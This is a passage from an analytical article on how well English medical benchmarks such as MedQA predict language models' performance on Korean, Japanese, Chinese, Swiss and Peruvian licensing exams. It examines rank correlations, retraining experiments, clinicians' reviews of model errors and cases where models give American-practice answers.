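Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's ranks on the two tests. Identical orders give a ρ of 1, reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give about 0. On MedQA, for example, Llama 3.1 70B ranks first, Qwen2.5-72B second, Gemma 2 27B third and Llama 3.1 8B fourth. On the Korean exams, the first two swap, each moving one place, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12 ÷ 60, or 0.8.

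For comparison, Kweon and colleagues took scores on four general English tests from a public leaderboard of open models:

| English test | Content | Correlation with KorMedMCQA | Correlation with MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | American-style medical questions | 0.763 | – |
| IFEval | Following instructions about form | 0.769 | 0.840 |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic subjects | 0.754 | 0.928 |
| BBH | Reasoning puzzles | 0.728 | 0.909 |
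| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 0.535 | 0.737 |

The study also reports Kendall's τ, which is based on how many pairs of models rank in the same order on both tests. Its value implies that the model ahead on MedQA was also ahead on the Korean exams in about 79% of pairs. The equivalent figure for MedQA and MMLU-Pro is about 90%.

MedQA scores therefore correlate more closely with scores on a general academic test than with those on another medical exam. Kweon and colleagues conclude that the American and Korean questions represent distinct medical contexts and that MedQA is not a reliable stand-in for the Korean exams. KorMedMCQA also correlates less closely than MedQA with every general test, which they take as a sign that each language needs its own medical tests.

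### Problems with the inference

The objections below are an analysis of the published scores, not findings of the study.

KorMedMCQA is the only one of the six tests that isn't in English. Some models read Korean much better than others of similar general ability, and that alone would lower the test's correlation with all five English tests. KorMedMCQA also correlates far less than MedQA does with BBH, whose puzzles have nothing to do with American treatment guidelines. Korean law and guidelines could contribute if some models learned more about them than others, but some models' weak Korean could produce the whole pattern even if the medicine in the two countries were identical.

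MMLU-Pro is also closer to medicine than the comparison implies. *Benchmarking and Adapting LLMs for English–Swedish Medical Question Answering* (Molavi, Su and colleagues, 2026) took 818 health questions from it.

Some of the Korean scores look like scoring failures. Gemma 2 9B got 20.7% on the doctors' exam, about what guessing would earn, but 61.7% on the nurses' exam. Qwen2.5-7B got 51.5% on the doctors' exam but only 27.3% on the nurses' exam, where its predecessor Qwen2-7B scored 66.9%. The likely cause, as with Gemma 2 2B's 13% on the doctors' exam, is replies that the scoring script couldn't parse. A model whose replies are misread falls far down the Korean ranking but keeps its place on MedQA, which lowers the correlation.

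The appendix lists scores on all the tests for 33 open models. Recalculating from them reproduces the published 0.928 between MedQA and MMLU-Pro, but the Korean results depend on which scores are used:

| Korean score | Correlation with MedQA | With IFEval | With MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' exam only | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Doctors' exam, without Gemma 2 9B and 2B | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
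| Average of the four exams | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.77 |

The published correlations are close to those in the first row, so they seem to describe the doctors' exam and not the full set. MedQA predicts the average of the four Korean exams better than MMLU-Pro does, which would be expected if MedQA and the Korean exams covered some of the same medicine. Without the two Gemma models, which score no better than chance on the doctors' exam, the best predictor of that exam is IFEval, which contains no medicine. With only 33 models, a correlation of 0.76 is uncertain by more than 0.1 in either direction, so the order of the predictors means little.

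Using the four-exam average, three of the 33 models account for more than half of the sum of squared rank differences (Σd²) between the Korean exams and MedQA. EXAONE, a Korean model, ranks 9th on the Korean exams and 24th on MedQA. Microsoft's Phi-3-medium and Phi-3-mini, which were trained mostly on English, rank 21st and 30th on the Korean exams but 8th and 18th on MedQA. Leaving out these three models raises the correlation from 0.84 to 0.92, almost as high as the correlation between MedQA and MMLU-Pro. Dropping the worst-fitting cases always raises a correlation, but these three are also the models one would expect to be unusually strong or weak in Korean.

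Even a perfect rank correlation wouldn't show that MedQA can replace a Korean exam. If every model answered every question on Korean health law incorrectly, their ranking would stay the same. This is a real possibility, since health professionals who reviewed a sample of the errors attributed about a third to gaps in knowledge of Korean rules. Rank correlation can help a hospital choose between models, but it doesn't measure whether the best one is good enough.

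The language problem has probably shrunk since 2024. The 33 models answered without written reasoning. Molavi and colleagues tested six models with and without reasoning on the same questions in English and Swedish, and reasoning cut the average language gap from 6.2 points to 1.7. If language caused most of the disagreement between MedQA and KorMedMCQA, repeating the 33-model study with current reasoning models should produce a higher correlation.

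The Indian questions in MedMCQA are in English, so they allow a comparison without a language barrier. Since 2023, models have improved by similar amounts on MedQA and MedMCQA. The best MedQA score rose 8.6 points, from GPT-4's 86.1% to 94.7%, and the best MedMCQA score is 10.1 points above that of the strongest 2023 model. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports that recent progress is concentrated on MedQA, but it measures the MedQA gain from 2022, when the best score was 60.2%, and the MedMCQA gain from 2023. The best MedMCQA score is still below that of experts and, unlike the best MedQA score, isn't close to the maximum, so a high MedQA score is a poor guide to the level a model will reach on the Indian questions.

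### What extra training changes

Comparing a model with a retrained version of itself avoids many of these problems, because the two share most of their training. Kweon and colleagues tested several such pairs. Meditron3 and Meerkat are Llama models trained further on English medical material, and EEVE is a version of the model SOLAR trained further on Korean material, none of it specifically medical.

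| Original model | Retrained model | Change on MedQA | Change on KorMedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Meditron3-70B | +0.2 | −0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meditron3-8B | −1.3 | −1.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | Meerkat-70B | +2.0 | −0.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | Meerkat-8B | +0.2 | −0.8 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | EEVE 10.8B | −1.0 | +6.1 |

Kweon and colleagues conclude that English medical training helps on MedQA but does little for Korean. The evidence is thin, because the training hardly helped on MedQA either. The gain was 0.2 points, or about three questions, and Meditron3-8B lost points on both tests. But the first Meditron-70B, built on Llama 2, scored 9.3 points higher than Llama 2's 70B chat model on MedQA and 9.9 points higher on the Korean exams. Some of the difference may have other causes, since the chat model isn't the exact version that Meditron's developers started from. Still, English medical training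 seems able to improve Korean results when the original model has large gaps in its medical knowledge.

EEVE's gain of 6.1 points is about 180 questions, far too many to be luck. It scored higher than SOLAR on all four exams. Similarly, the Polish-trained Bielik scored higher in Polish than in English. The obvious explanation is that EEVE's Korean is better, but it may also have picked up some local knowledge, because Korean text mentions Korean hospitals, insurance and law.

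A larger Korean model gives weaker evidence. In *Expanding Foundational Language Capabilities in Open-Source LLMs through a Korean Case Study* (2025), the Korean-trained Llama-3-Motif-102B scored 77.2% on the doctors' questions, compared with 71.6% for Llama 3.1 70B and 76.5% for GPT-4. Motif's lead over GPT-4 is about two questions, and its lead over Llama may be due to its size, since it has almost 50% more parameters.

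### The same American questions in another language

Sukeda (2024), in *Development and bilingual evaluation of Japanese medical large language model*, held the medical content fixed and changed only its language. The starting point was Qwen2-7B, a small general model. One copy was trained on 10,178 American exam questions in English, and another on the same questions after a doctor had translated them into Japanese. Both then took Japan's doctors' exam in the original and in English translation:

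| Training | Japanese exam in Japanese | Japanese exam in English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6% | 46.4% |
| American questions in English | 41.5% | 47.7% |
| American questions in Japanese | 48.6% | 51.1% |

On the original Japanese exam, the copy trained in Japanese scored seven points higher than the one trained in English. This training included no Japanese law or guidelines for either copy, so local content can't explain the difference. Sukeda also trained some copies on articles from a Japanese internal medicine journal first. Adding the translated American questions then produced the best result on the original exam, 52.3%, while adding the English ones left the score at 44.2%.

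OpenBioLLM-70B, an English medical version of Llama 3 70B, shows a larger split. It scored 20 points higher than Llama 3 on the English translation of the Japanese exam but 7.5 points lower on the original. If those figures are right, its extra medical knowledge helped with the exam's questions, but the model couldn't use it in Japanese.

The scoring method is a reason for caution. Sukeda required models to write out the text of the chosen option instead of its letter, and accepted close matches. A model trained to answer in English might select the right option but fail to reproduce its text in Japanese. Llama 3 70B scored 57.7% on MedQA under this method and 75.9% in the Korean study, although Sukeda also compressed the large models to fit the available hardware. Some of OpenBioLLM's 20-point gain may therefore come from learning to answer in the required form. This explanation fits Qwen2-7B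 less well, because training in Japanese also raised its score on the English version.

Molavi and colleagues found that training on translated questions can also help models with Swedish exams. They trained two very small models, of 1.2 and 1.7 billion parameters, on translated questions from English sets and on worked solutions by larger models. Most of the questions came from India's MedMCQA, and most of the rest came from MedQA. The best version of each model gained 28 to 44 points on two sets of exam questions written in Sweden. Both models were very weak before this training, and the smaller one got only 23.5% on translated test questions, so much of the gain must come from learning to work through multiple-choice questions at all. But foreign questions can evidently teach a model much of what Swedish examiners test.

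These experiments suggest that much medical knowledge carries over between countries once a model can use it in the right language. They don't show that the models learned local rules, because none of the results separate questions about them from the rest. Sukeda warns that training on American exams could pass on biases particular to American medicine.

### Models from China and the United States

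On China's 2021 licensing exam, Wang and colleagues found a gap of about 20 points between DeepSeek's and OpenAI's models. Yao, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in the Non-English Context*, found a much smaller difference on the 2023 exam, using older Chinese models. They tested five models trained mainly on Chinese and two trained mainly on English:

| Model | Main training language | 600 exam questions |
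|---|---|---|
| Baichuan3-Turbo | Chinese | 86.7% |
| GPT-4o | English | 83.8% |
| ERNIE 3.5 | Chinese | 80.8% |
| GLM-4 | Chinese | 79.3% |
| Kimi | Chinese | 76.3% |
| Yi-Large-Turbo | Chinese | 69.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | English | 48.0% |

GPT-4o beat four of the five Chinese models, and almost 18 points separated the best Chinese model from the worst, so a model's main training language is a poor predictor of its score by itself. GPT-4o's score fell to 81.0% when it received the questions in English, so weak Chinese doesn't explain why it trailed Baichuan. Yao and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to differences in training data, including data on disease patterns, traditional medicine and policy.

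In Yao and colleagues' breakdown, GPT-4o had the best score of the seven models on policy and ethics questions, with 85.7%, and four of the Chinese models did worse on these than on professional knowledge. These scores don't suggest that policy was a particular weakness for GPT-4o. Yao and colleagues suggest that English-trained models may take account of differences between countries. But there were only 28 such questions, of which GPT-4o answered 24 correctly, so different answers to two or three could reverse the result.

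Llama's score of 48% needs a different explanation. Three doctors wrote 100 new questions in the style of the exam to check whether the models had already seen the real ones. Llama scored 74% on the new questions, while the other models' scores stayed broadly similar. Llama also improved markedly on the real exam when the prompt included worked examples. Yao and colleagues suspect that Llama's Chinese is poor, but trouble with the answer format seems at least as likely, since the new questions were also in Chinese. If the format was the problem, the 48% is weak evidence about the effect of English training.

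*Bridging the Knowledge-Action Gap by Evaluating LLMs in Dynamic Dental Clinical Scenarios* (Ma, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 2,066 questions from China's dental licensing exam and 2,192 English questions. It also tested them on guidelines and simulated consultations in both languages. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro did about equally well in Chinese and English. DeepSeek V3.2 did noticeably better on the Chinese exam questions than on the English questions. MedGPT, a Chinese medical model, scored about 0.58 out of 1 in Chinese consultations and 0.41 in English.

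The English questions differ from the Chinese ones and come from India's MedMCQA, so this isn't a comparison with American dentistry. If the Indian questions were simply harder, GPT-5.2 and Gemini should have scored lower on them too. The difference between models therefore shows that training matters, but not whether DeepSeek lacks English dental vocabulary or knowledge of what Indian examiners expect. Several of the researchers work for Medlinker, the company behind MedGPT, which is a reason to treat that model's high overall scores with some care.

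A test of whether models can name medical guidelines comes closer to measuring local knowledge. In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026) extracted 32,155 recommendations from guidelines issued in nine countries and regions and by two international organizations. For each recommendation, they generated a conversation in which a doctor applies it. The model had to spot the recommendation and name the guideline it came from without being given the title.

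GPT-5 named the right guideline 29.7% of the time, compared with 13.2% for DeepSeek-R1 and 8.0% for Qwen3-32B. For mainland China, DeepSeek-R1 and both Qwen3 models did better than GPT-5, even though one of the Qwen3 models has only 4 billion parameters. A model that small is unlikely to beat GPT-5 by reasoning better, so its training data probably contained more Chinese guidelines or more references to them.

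None of the eight models named more than 60% of the guidelines from any country or organization, but all of them recognised over 70% of the recommendations when they appeared in a conversation. A doctor in China would care more about whether a model gives the recommended advice than whether it can name the guideline. GPT-5 was also the most likely to give that advice when it had to continue the conversation itself, at 63.2% overall compared with 50.0% for DeepSeek-R1.

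Comparing Chinese and American models can't separate the effects of language, guidelines and titles, because Chinese training text teaches a model all three together. An experiment with four copies of one model could separate them. Two copies would train on Korean medical law and guidelines, one in Korean and one in English translation, and the other two would train on American material in the same two languages. All four would then take the Korean exam in Korean. If the copy trained on American material in Korean scored as well as the copy trained on Korean material in Korean, language would matter most. If it scored lower on law and treatment, local content would matter too. Sukeda's comparison of American questions in English and Japanese is the American half of such an experiment.

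## What doctors find when they read the wrong answers

When a language model explains its answer, a doctor can read the explanation and judge what went wrong. Kweon and colleagues had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro reason in writing about their Korean questions. From the questions that at least two of the three models had missed, they drew 200 at random, 50 for each of four professions. One doctor, one nurse, one pharmacist and one dentist each read 50 and gave a reason for the errors.

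In *Performance of Generative Pretrained Transformer on the National Medical Licensing Examination*, Tanaka, Nakata and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 on the 262 text questions in Japan's February 2023 medical licensing exam. GPT-4 failed on 56 of them, and the researchers sorted all of these failures by cause.

| Cause | Korea, 200 questions | Japan, 56 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Missing medical knowledge | 36% | 59% |
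| Missing knowledge of the country's rules or health system | 34% | 30% |
| Faulty clinical reasoning | 24% | No such category |
| Arithmetic | No such category | 7% |
| Faulty question or answer key | 6% | No such category |
| Other | No such category | 4% |

The results are closer than they look. Tanaka and colleagues had no category for faulty reasoning, and the Korean figures for knowledge and reasoning add up to 60%, almost the same as Japan's 59% for knowledge alone. The shares for national rules were 34% and 30%, and chance could explain that difference in samples this small.

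In Japan, 17 errors concerned the country's own laws, guidelines or health system, and 14 of those were in public health. Only one public health error was classed as a gap in medical knowledge. The rest of those gaps were spread over 19 other fields, and endocrinology had the most, with six.

A third of the errors is a much smaller share of the exam. The three models missed 9%, 12% and 17% of the Korean questions. At least two models missed each question in the reviewers' pool, so the pool can hold at most 19% of all questions, half the sum of those rates, and 34% of that is about 6.5%. This ceiling is rough because the review weighted the four professions equally, although the models missed far more of the dentists' questions than the nurses'. In Japan, the 17 local errors were also 6.5% of the questions.

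GPT-4 got 78.6% of the Japanese text questions right. On MedQA, the base version of GPT-4 scored 86.1%, and Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can generalist foundation models outcompete special-purpose tuning?*, later reached 90.2% with better prompts. If GPT-4 had answered all 17 local questions correctly, its Japanese score would have risen by 6.5 points to 85.1%, closing more than half of the gap to either MedQA score. That assumption is generous, and the Japanese and MedQA results come from different prompts. But GPT-4 translated each Japanese question into English before answering, which makes weak Japanese a less likely explanation for the gap. Translation did cause some errors, including one where GPT-4 lost track of an instruction about rounding.

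### An unpaid bill and a rebreathing bag

One Korean question is about a man with no known relatives who receives emergency care for a simple fracture in a rural county and runs off without paying. The candidate must say whom the hospital can ask to cover the patient's share of the bill. The correct answer is the head of the Health Insurance Review and Assessment Service. GPT-4o and Gemini chose the head of the national health insurer, and Claude chose the county governor.

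According to the reviewer, all three models were right that a hospital can recover such a bill but wrong about which office to ask. Claude and Gemini also cited different articles of the same law for the rule, so at least one citation was wrong. Both wrong answers are Korean officials, and nothing in American practice would lead a model to either.

Kweon and colleagues' example of faulty reasoning is less clear-cut. A woman has tingling around her mouth and in her hands and feet three hours after surgery to remove half of her thyroid. All three models gave low calcium, a known complication, as the likely cause and chose a calcium injection. But her calcium is only borderline low, and she is breathing 29 times a minute, which has lowered the carbon dioxide in her blood. The correct answer is a rebreathing bag, which makes her breathe some of the carbon dioxide back in.

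The reviewer added that doctors generally reserve calcium injections for levels below 7.2 mg/dL, and the patient's was 8.6. If the model hadn't learned this threshold, the error would fit just as well under missing knowledge.

Standards of care might also matter. Tanaka and colleagues list a similar treatment, breathing into a paper bag, among GPT-4's potentially outdated answers because it can harm patients whose rapid breathing is caused by lung disease. The Korean patient's oxygen was normal, so the two judgements don't conflict. But a doctor who had learned to avoid rebreathing might still hesitate over the Korean answer, and the label "clinical reasoning" doesn't reflect that possibility.

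### The duties of a public health centre

Kasai and colleagues reproduce a Japanese question about the duties of public health centres, the local government offices that handle matters such as infectious disease and food hygiene. ChatGPT chose a duty of the quarantine stations, which belong to the national government and screen arrivals at ports and airports.

The mistake concerns Japan, but the answer would be wrong in the United States too. There, the federal government also handles quarantine at ports and airports, while state and local health departments deal with domestic outbreaks. Treating a Japanese health centre as an American county health department should therefore have ruled out the quarantine option. More likely, ChatGPT lacked information about how Japan divides the work, or it confused two offices with similar names (*hokenjo* and *ken'ekijo*).

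An answer based on US practice would have given the health centre a task that American health departments perform and Japanese ones don't, perhaps routine childhood vaccination. Many American health departments offer it, but in Japan it is handled by the municipalities, most of which have no public health centre of their own. A reviewer using Tanaka and colleagues' categories would call both errors Japan-specific, because that category depends on the subject of the question, whichever option the model chose.

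The question already names a Japanese institution, so adding the country to the prompt would probably change nothing. Adding a short text about the two offices should help if ChatGPT lacked the fact, and Kasai and colleagues suggest letting models look up such facts. They also ran ChatGPT on English translations of the exams and released the answers, which could show whether it had misread the Japanese.

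If many students also chose the quarantine option, it may just be a good distractor, so their answers would be worth checking. This is also only one question, answered by a model from early 2023.

### Newer models make fewer local errors

By 2025, errors about Japanese rules had become much rarer on the doctors' exam. Liu, Okuhara and colleagues (2026), in *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, tested GPT-5, Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 793 questions from the 2019 and 2025 exams. The models scored between 95.6% and 97.2%. A doctor and a medical student read the wrong answers that came with an explanation, and they found three main patterns:

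- choosing extra options when only one was right
- misreading images, mostly by confusing left and right on X-rays and CT scans
- putting the wrong action first in complicated cases.

None of these has to do with Japanese law or public health. The rest could include some local errors, but not many, because each model missed only 14 to 17 of the 590 text questions. Even if all of those errors were about Japan, they would make up less than 3% of the questions, compared with 6.5% for GPT-4 on the 2023 exam.

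Liu and colleagues also conclude that the models get about 99% of general questions (those without a patient case) right, but the paper's counts for the two years add up to only 95% to 97%, about the same as for patient cases. If the 99% figure were correct, it would be good evidence that models now know the local facts, because questions on law and institutions are presumably mostly general ones.

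Specialist questions may be different. *Performance of Reasoning and Comparator Large Language Models on Nephrology Multiple-choice Questions* (2026) tested four models on 209 Japanese questions about kidney disease. All four missed the same 15, many of which depended on Japanese guidelines or statistics. One was about how common anaemia is among Japanese kidney patients who are not on dialysis. The models relied on the general rule that anaemia gets worse as the disease progresses, but the answer came from a large Japanese survey.

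A survey result can't be worked out through medical reasoning, so this is a clear case of a missing local fact. On another of the 15 questions that every model missed, about the risk groups for high blood pressure, the models followed international standards instead of the Japanese guideline. These 15 questions make up only 7% of the set, though, and selecting the ones every model missed favors obscure facts.

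### Reviews from China and Switzerland

In China, Wang, Qin and Wu (2026), in *Performance stability despite iteration*, tested ChatGPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 on the 600 questions of the 2025 licensing exam. ChatGPT made 64 errors and DeepSeek 32. The researchers sorted these into four types:

| Type of error | ChatGPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Informational (missing, outdated or misremembered knowledge) | 47 | 24 |
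| Logical | 15 | 8 |
| Statistical | 0 | 0 |
| Ambiguous (misread question or instruction) | 2 | 0 |

The raters agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.92 (1 means full agreement and 0 means no more than chance). But raters can agree on a category that is too broad to be useful. "Informational error" would cover a Chinese regulation the model never learned, an enzyme it failed to recall and an American treatment it recommended. *Potential of ChatGPT to Pass the Japanese Medical and Healthcare Professional National* (Ishida and Hanada, 2024), a review of 22 studies, includes one that attributed all of ChatGPT's errors to "wrong information", an even broader label.

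The exam tests health regulations, which are local knowledge, in the first of its four units, along with basic science and preventive medicine. ChatGPT got only six fewer questions right than DeepSeek in that unit, but 17 fewer in Unit 2, which covers the heart, urinary tract, muscles and bones, and hormones. Regulations therefore can't explain most of the 32-question gap between the two models.

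Chinese treatment standards might explain more of the gap, but the same two models were only one question apart in Unit 2 of the 2024 exam. If ChatGPT's answers regularly followed foreign standards in these fields, it should have scored well below the other model in both years.

Two senior clinicians also judged how dangerous each error would be. They rated 38 of ChatGPT's 64 errors and 15 of DeepSeek's 32 as high-risk, including every wrong diagnosis. These ratings are useful because the cause of an error is a poor guide to the harm it could do. Not knowing a national rule could lead to a mistake about who pays a runaway patient's bill, which costs the hospital money, or to a wrong drug dose, which could kill someone.

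Reviewers in Switzerland also looked for errors about local circumstances. In *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Multilingual Medical Multiple-Choice Questions*, Strasser, Anschuetz and colleagues (2026) used 114 official practice questions for the Swiss licensing exam. They asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to explain their answers to the questions they had missed. GPT-4o again got 12 wrong, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet again got 13 wrong. Two doctors and a final-year medical student read the explanations and sorted the errors into faulty reasoning, wrong facts and misunderstood context, meaning local customs or the way Swiss care works.

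The reviewers' example of a context error is about a two-year-old who has had a three-minute seizure and seems to have a fever. His parents phone their doctor's practice at 5 pm. Claude's answer was to send him straight to an emergency centre, but the correct answer is to see him at the practice that day. The reviewers note that Swiss family doctors offer urgent appointments and that the answer varies by country.

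The reason for Claude's error here is unclear. Claude may not have known about the appointments, may have assumed another country's system, or may just have been cautious. It gave only medical reasons for its answer, such as ruling out meningitis. The reviewers thought that Swiss candidates might argue about the answer too.

Another Swiss question shows how an outdated answer key can make a model appear wrong. A four-year-old with eczema has had all his vaccinations under the Swiss schedule, and the candidate must choose the extra one he needs. The keyed answer is chickenpox, but the schedule has included that vaccine in infancy since 2023, so none of the options is right any more. GPT-4o's response correctly noted that chickenpox was already in the schedule, but then chose influenza and gave a poor reason for it. The reviewers found three questions with doubtful keys among the roughly 20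 that at least one of the models had missed.

### How far the reviews can be trusted

A model's explanation doesn't always match its answer. In *Performance of ChatGPT-4 on Taiwanese Traditional Chinese Medicine Licensing Examinations* (2025), a reviewer found that 24% of GPT-4's answers conflicted with its explanations. Of 267 wrong answers, 46 came with a correct explanation. Claude also gave a correct explanation with a wrong answer on a Swiss question about a boy who cut his finger and can no longer bend its two outer joints. It wrote that both flexor tendons must be damaged, then chose the option with only one of them. A reviewer can call this faulty reasoning, but can't tell from the explanation why Claude picked that option.

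The Korean review has the weakest safeguards. Only one doctor read each question, so we can't tell whether a second would have put the thyroid case under missing knowledge. The review also covered only questions that at least two models missed, which are more likely to involve gaps that models share, such as Korean law, and less likely to involve one model's careless slips. The 34% may therefore be too high for any single model. Tanaka and colleagues included every error that GPT-4 made and still got 30%, which suggests that the selection didn't distort the Korean figure very much.

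A bigger problem is that most of these reviews can't identify answers that follow American practice. If a model gave a Korean patient the American treatment for a kidney infection, the reviewer could classify the error as missing clinical knowledge, missing knowledge of Korean rules or faulty reasoning. We therefore can't treat the 34% as the share of American answers, and the other 66% may include some.

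In *Knowledge localization is associated with higher performance of domestic large language models*, Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2026) reviewed GPT-5's errors on the Chinese radiation oncology questions, which two senior specialists sorted independently. They had categories for answers that follow foreign guidelines or foreign statistics, but their only other category was for hallucinations and faulty logic. An error caused by missing knowledge of a Chinese rule, with no foreign rule used in its place, would not fit any category. They also had to leave out 64 of the 140 errors because the explanations were missing or unclear.

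Reviewers could avoid this by asking, for each error, whether the correct answer would be the same in the United States and whether the model's answer would be right there. ChatGPT's answer about the health centre would still be wrong in the United States, but its answer about the kidney infection would be right. Reviewers can answer both questions without guessing how the model reached its answer, but for the second they need to know American practice as well as the local rules.

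## Wrong answers that match American practice

A US-default answer, which is wrong under the local key but right in the United States, doesn't by itself prove that a model has a habit of following American practice. A strong case that American practice drew the model to its answer would need four things:

1. A current American guideline endorses the option the model chose.
2. The local key differs for a documented reason, such as a national guideline, a law or an approved dose.
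3. Models choose the option more often than the other distractors, and more often than local candidates who miss the question do.
4. The answer changes when the prompt names the country or includes that country's guideline.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a model answers 200 Korean questions incorrectly. Each question has four wrong options, one of which is the American treatment, and the model picks that one 90 times. If its errors were spread evenly across the wrong options, it would pick the American one about 50 times. Chance would usually move that count by about six in either direction, so 90 is far too many to be luck.

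If 40% of the Korean candidates who miss these questions also choose the American option, the expected count is 80, and the model's 90 is within the range of chance. Its errors would then be weak evidence that it favors American practice, because people who trained in Korea choose the same wrong answer about as often.

Now suppose that only a quarter of those candidates chose the American option, so that 90 does stand out. The researcher puts the 90 questions to the model again in three ways:

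| Prompt | Correct answers out of 90 |
|---|---|
| The same question again | 5 |
| The same question, with Korea named | 30 |
| Korea named and the Korean guideline supplied | 75 |

Asking again without naming Korea corrects five answers, so naming Korea accounts for about 25 corrections. On those questions the model probably knew the Korean rule but didn't apply it, which is consistent with a habit of following American practice. Giving the model the guideline corrects another 45 answers, where it more likely didn't know the rule. For the last 15, it would be worth checking whether the Korean answer key is still correct.

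### Candidates from the exams

Published reviews of exam errors seldom print enough to check all four conditions. Three of the wrong answers they describe come fairly close:

| Question | Accepted answer | Models' answer | Link to American practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk groups for high blood pressure (Japan) | Japanese guideline | International standards | International, not specifically American |
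| Toddler after a three-minute seizure (Switzerland) | See him at the practice that day | Send him to an emergency centre | Reviewers say only that the answer varies by country |
| Tingling after thyroid surgery (Korea) | Rebreathing bag | Calcium injection | The reviewer's objection was medical, not national |

Each case lacks a current American guideline that supports the models' answer. There may not be one for the Korean question. The reviewer rejected the injection because the patient's calcium was high enough that the patient didn't need it, and an American examiner might well agree. Another possible case is a Japanese question about diabetes in pregnancy, which belongs with the prohibited choices. Bui and colleagues compare osteoporosis guidelines and document a difference between the countries, but no exam question tests it.

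Some answers that look foreign are probably just outdated. Tanaka and colleagues print GPT-4's answer to a Japanese question about a patient with poorly controlled diabetes and retinal damage. GPT-4 recommended strict blood sugar control with a sulfonylurea, a common type of diabetes drug. Strict control at the start of treatment can make the retinal damage worse, and that risk doesn't depend on the country. GPT-4 also advised breathing into a paper bag, and Tanaka and colleagues suggest that a long-standing practice like this may outweigh newer advice because so much has been written about it online.

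Kweon and colleagues give acute pyelonephritis, a kidney infection, as an example of a condition treated differently in Korea and the United States, but they don't explain the difference or print a question on which a model gave the American treatment. They cite a 2011 article in *American Family Physician* for American practice and the Korean UTI Association's 2018 advice on antibiotics for Korean practice. The two sources are seven years apart, so some of the difference may be due to date rather than country.

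Antibiotic resistance could be a genuine local reason for the Korean advice to differ, because doctors choose a first antibiotic partly by how often the bacteria in their area resist it. But in that case, an American doctor who saw the Korean resistance figures might choose the same drug, since both countries would be applying the same rule to different resistance rates.

One of the solved questions that Kweon and colleagues put in their prompt is about a kidney infection in a 55-year-old woman with a fever and tenderness over her left kidney. The examinee has to name the likely bacterium, and *E. coli* would be the answer in both countries. To be a local item, the question would have to be about treatment, offer both countries' first choices, and describe a patient for whom the two guidelines differ.

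### Naming Peru

One study did name the country in an exam prompt. In *Performance of ChatGPT on the Peruvian National Licensing Medical Examination*, Flores-Cohaila, García-Vicente and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the 180 questions from Peru's 2022 exam, and it missed 25. They later asked it the missed questions again. If it was still wrong, they asked whether it was sure and told it to answer as a junior doctor. If that failed, they asked again and told it to answer as a Peruvian junior doctor. Four errors remained after these attempts.

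Naming Peru can explain little of this improvement. Flores-Cohaila and colleagues had marked the 13 questions that required knowledge specific to Peru, such as its guidelines or official documents. GPT-4 had missed only three of them, so at least 18 of the 21 corrections were on questions that did not require such knowledge.

The procedure could also only raise the score, because it asked GPT-4 "Are you sure?" only after a wrong answer. The question was therefore a hint to choose a different answer. A fairer test would also challenge right answers, and would compare prompts that specify a Peruvian doctor with prompts that give the doctor no nationality.

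### The Japanese dose of a stroke drug

A better-documented error comes from simulated consultations. Doctors use t-PA to dissolve the clot in some strokes, and too much can cause bleeding in the brain. The usual dose of alteplase, the standard form of t-PA, is 0.9 mg per kilogram of body weight in the United States and 0.6 mg in Japan.

Masuda, Yatsushiro and colleagues (2026), in *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation*, tested 18 models on ten fictional cases of stroke and related conditions. Each model played the doctor and a neurosurgeon played the patient, in Japanese. The model could ask up to 20 questions, one at a time, and then had to propose tests and treatments one by one. The same neurosurgeon scored its performance. The scoring rules listed critical mistakes, which could threaten the patient's life. A model that made one lost all 50 points for that half of the case.

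In one case, a man in his 60s needs urgent treatment for a stroke. Four models chose the Western dose of t-PA: Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B in October 2025, and Ring-2.6-1T and Kimi K2.6 in June 2026. Five others made a different critical mistake, such as giving the drug before checking his blood test results.

Between the two rounds, the models' average score rose from 48.7% to 69.5%, and critical mistakes fell from 14 to 3. But two of nine models still gave the wrong dose, the same number as in the first round, and this error accounted for two of the three critical mistakes in 2026. One of those two models, Kimi K2.6, had scored 480 out of 500 on Japan's 2026 licensing exam.

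The error meets the first two conditions, since both doses are documented. Four models are also unlikely to arrive at the same wrong dose by chance. But this is one case, each model went through it once, and the only evaluator knew which model was answering.

It is also unclear whether American practice is the cause. Three of the four models come from Chinese companies, and 0.9 mg is also the usual dose in Europe and China. The models may have given the dose that most of the world uses. Masuda and colleagues attribute the critical mistakes more to lapses in routine safety checks than to simple gaps in knowledge, but for the dose, a gap in knowledge seems at least as likely. There is no way to tell, because the opening instructions required the model to speak Japanese but didn't mention Japan, and the study didn't include a run with the Japanese guideline supplied.

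### The same patient under two sets of guidelines

Paired cases are a more direct test, because the patient's condition stays the same while the region changes. For *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) built 731 pairs from *BMJ Best Practice*, a reference work for doctors with a US edition and an International edition. The International edition draws on British, European and other guidelines as well as American ones. A Gemini model compared the editions on 82 topics, looking for real differences in treatments, doses or thresholds. The researchers' automated system then turned each difference into a patient case.

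One of the patients is a 46-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and otherwise low risk. The US edition recommends a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, for everyone aged 40 to 75 with this disease. The International edition follows British guidance, which tells doctors to estimate the patient's ten-year risk of heart disease or stroke and offer a statin if it is at least 10%. Her risk is 4.5%, so an American doctor should start the drug but a British doctor shouldn't. If a British exam included this question, starting the statin would be a US-default answer, and both guidelines could be cited as evidence.

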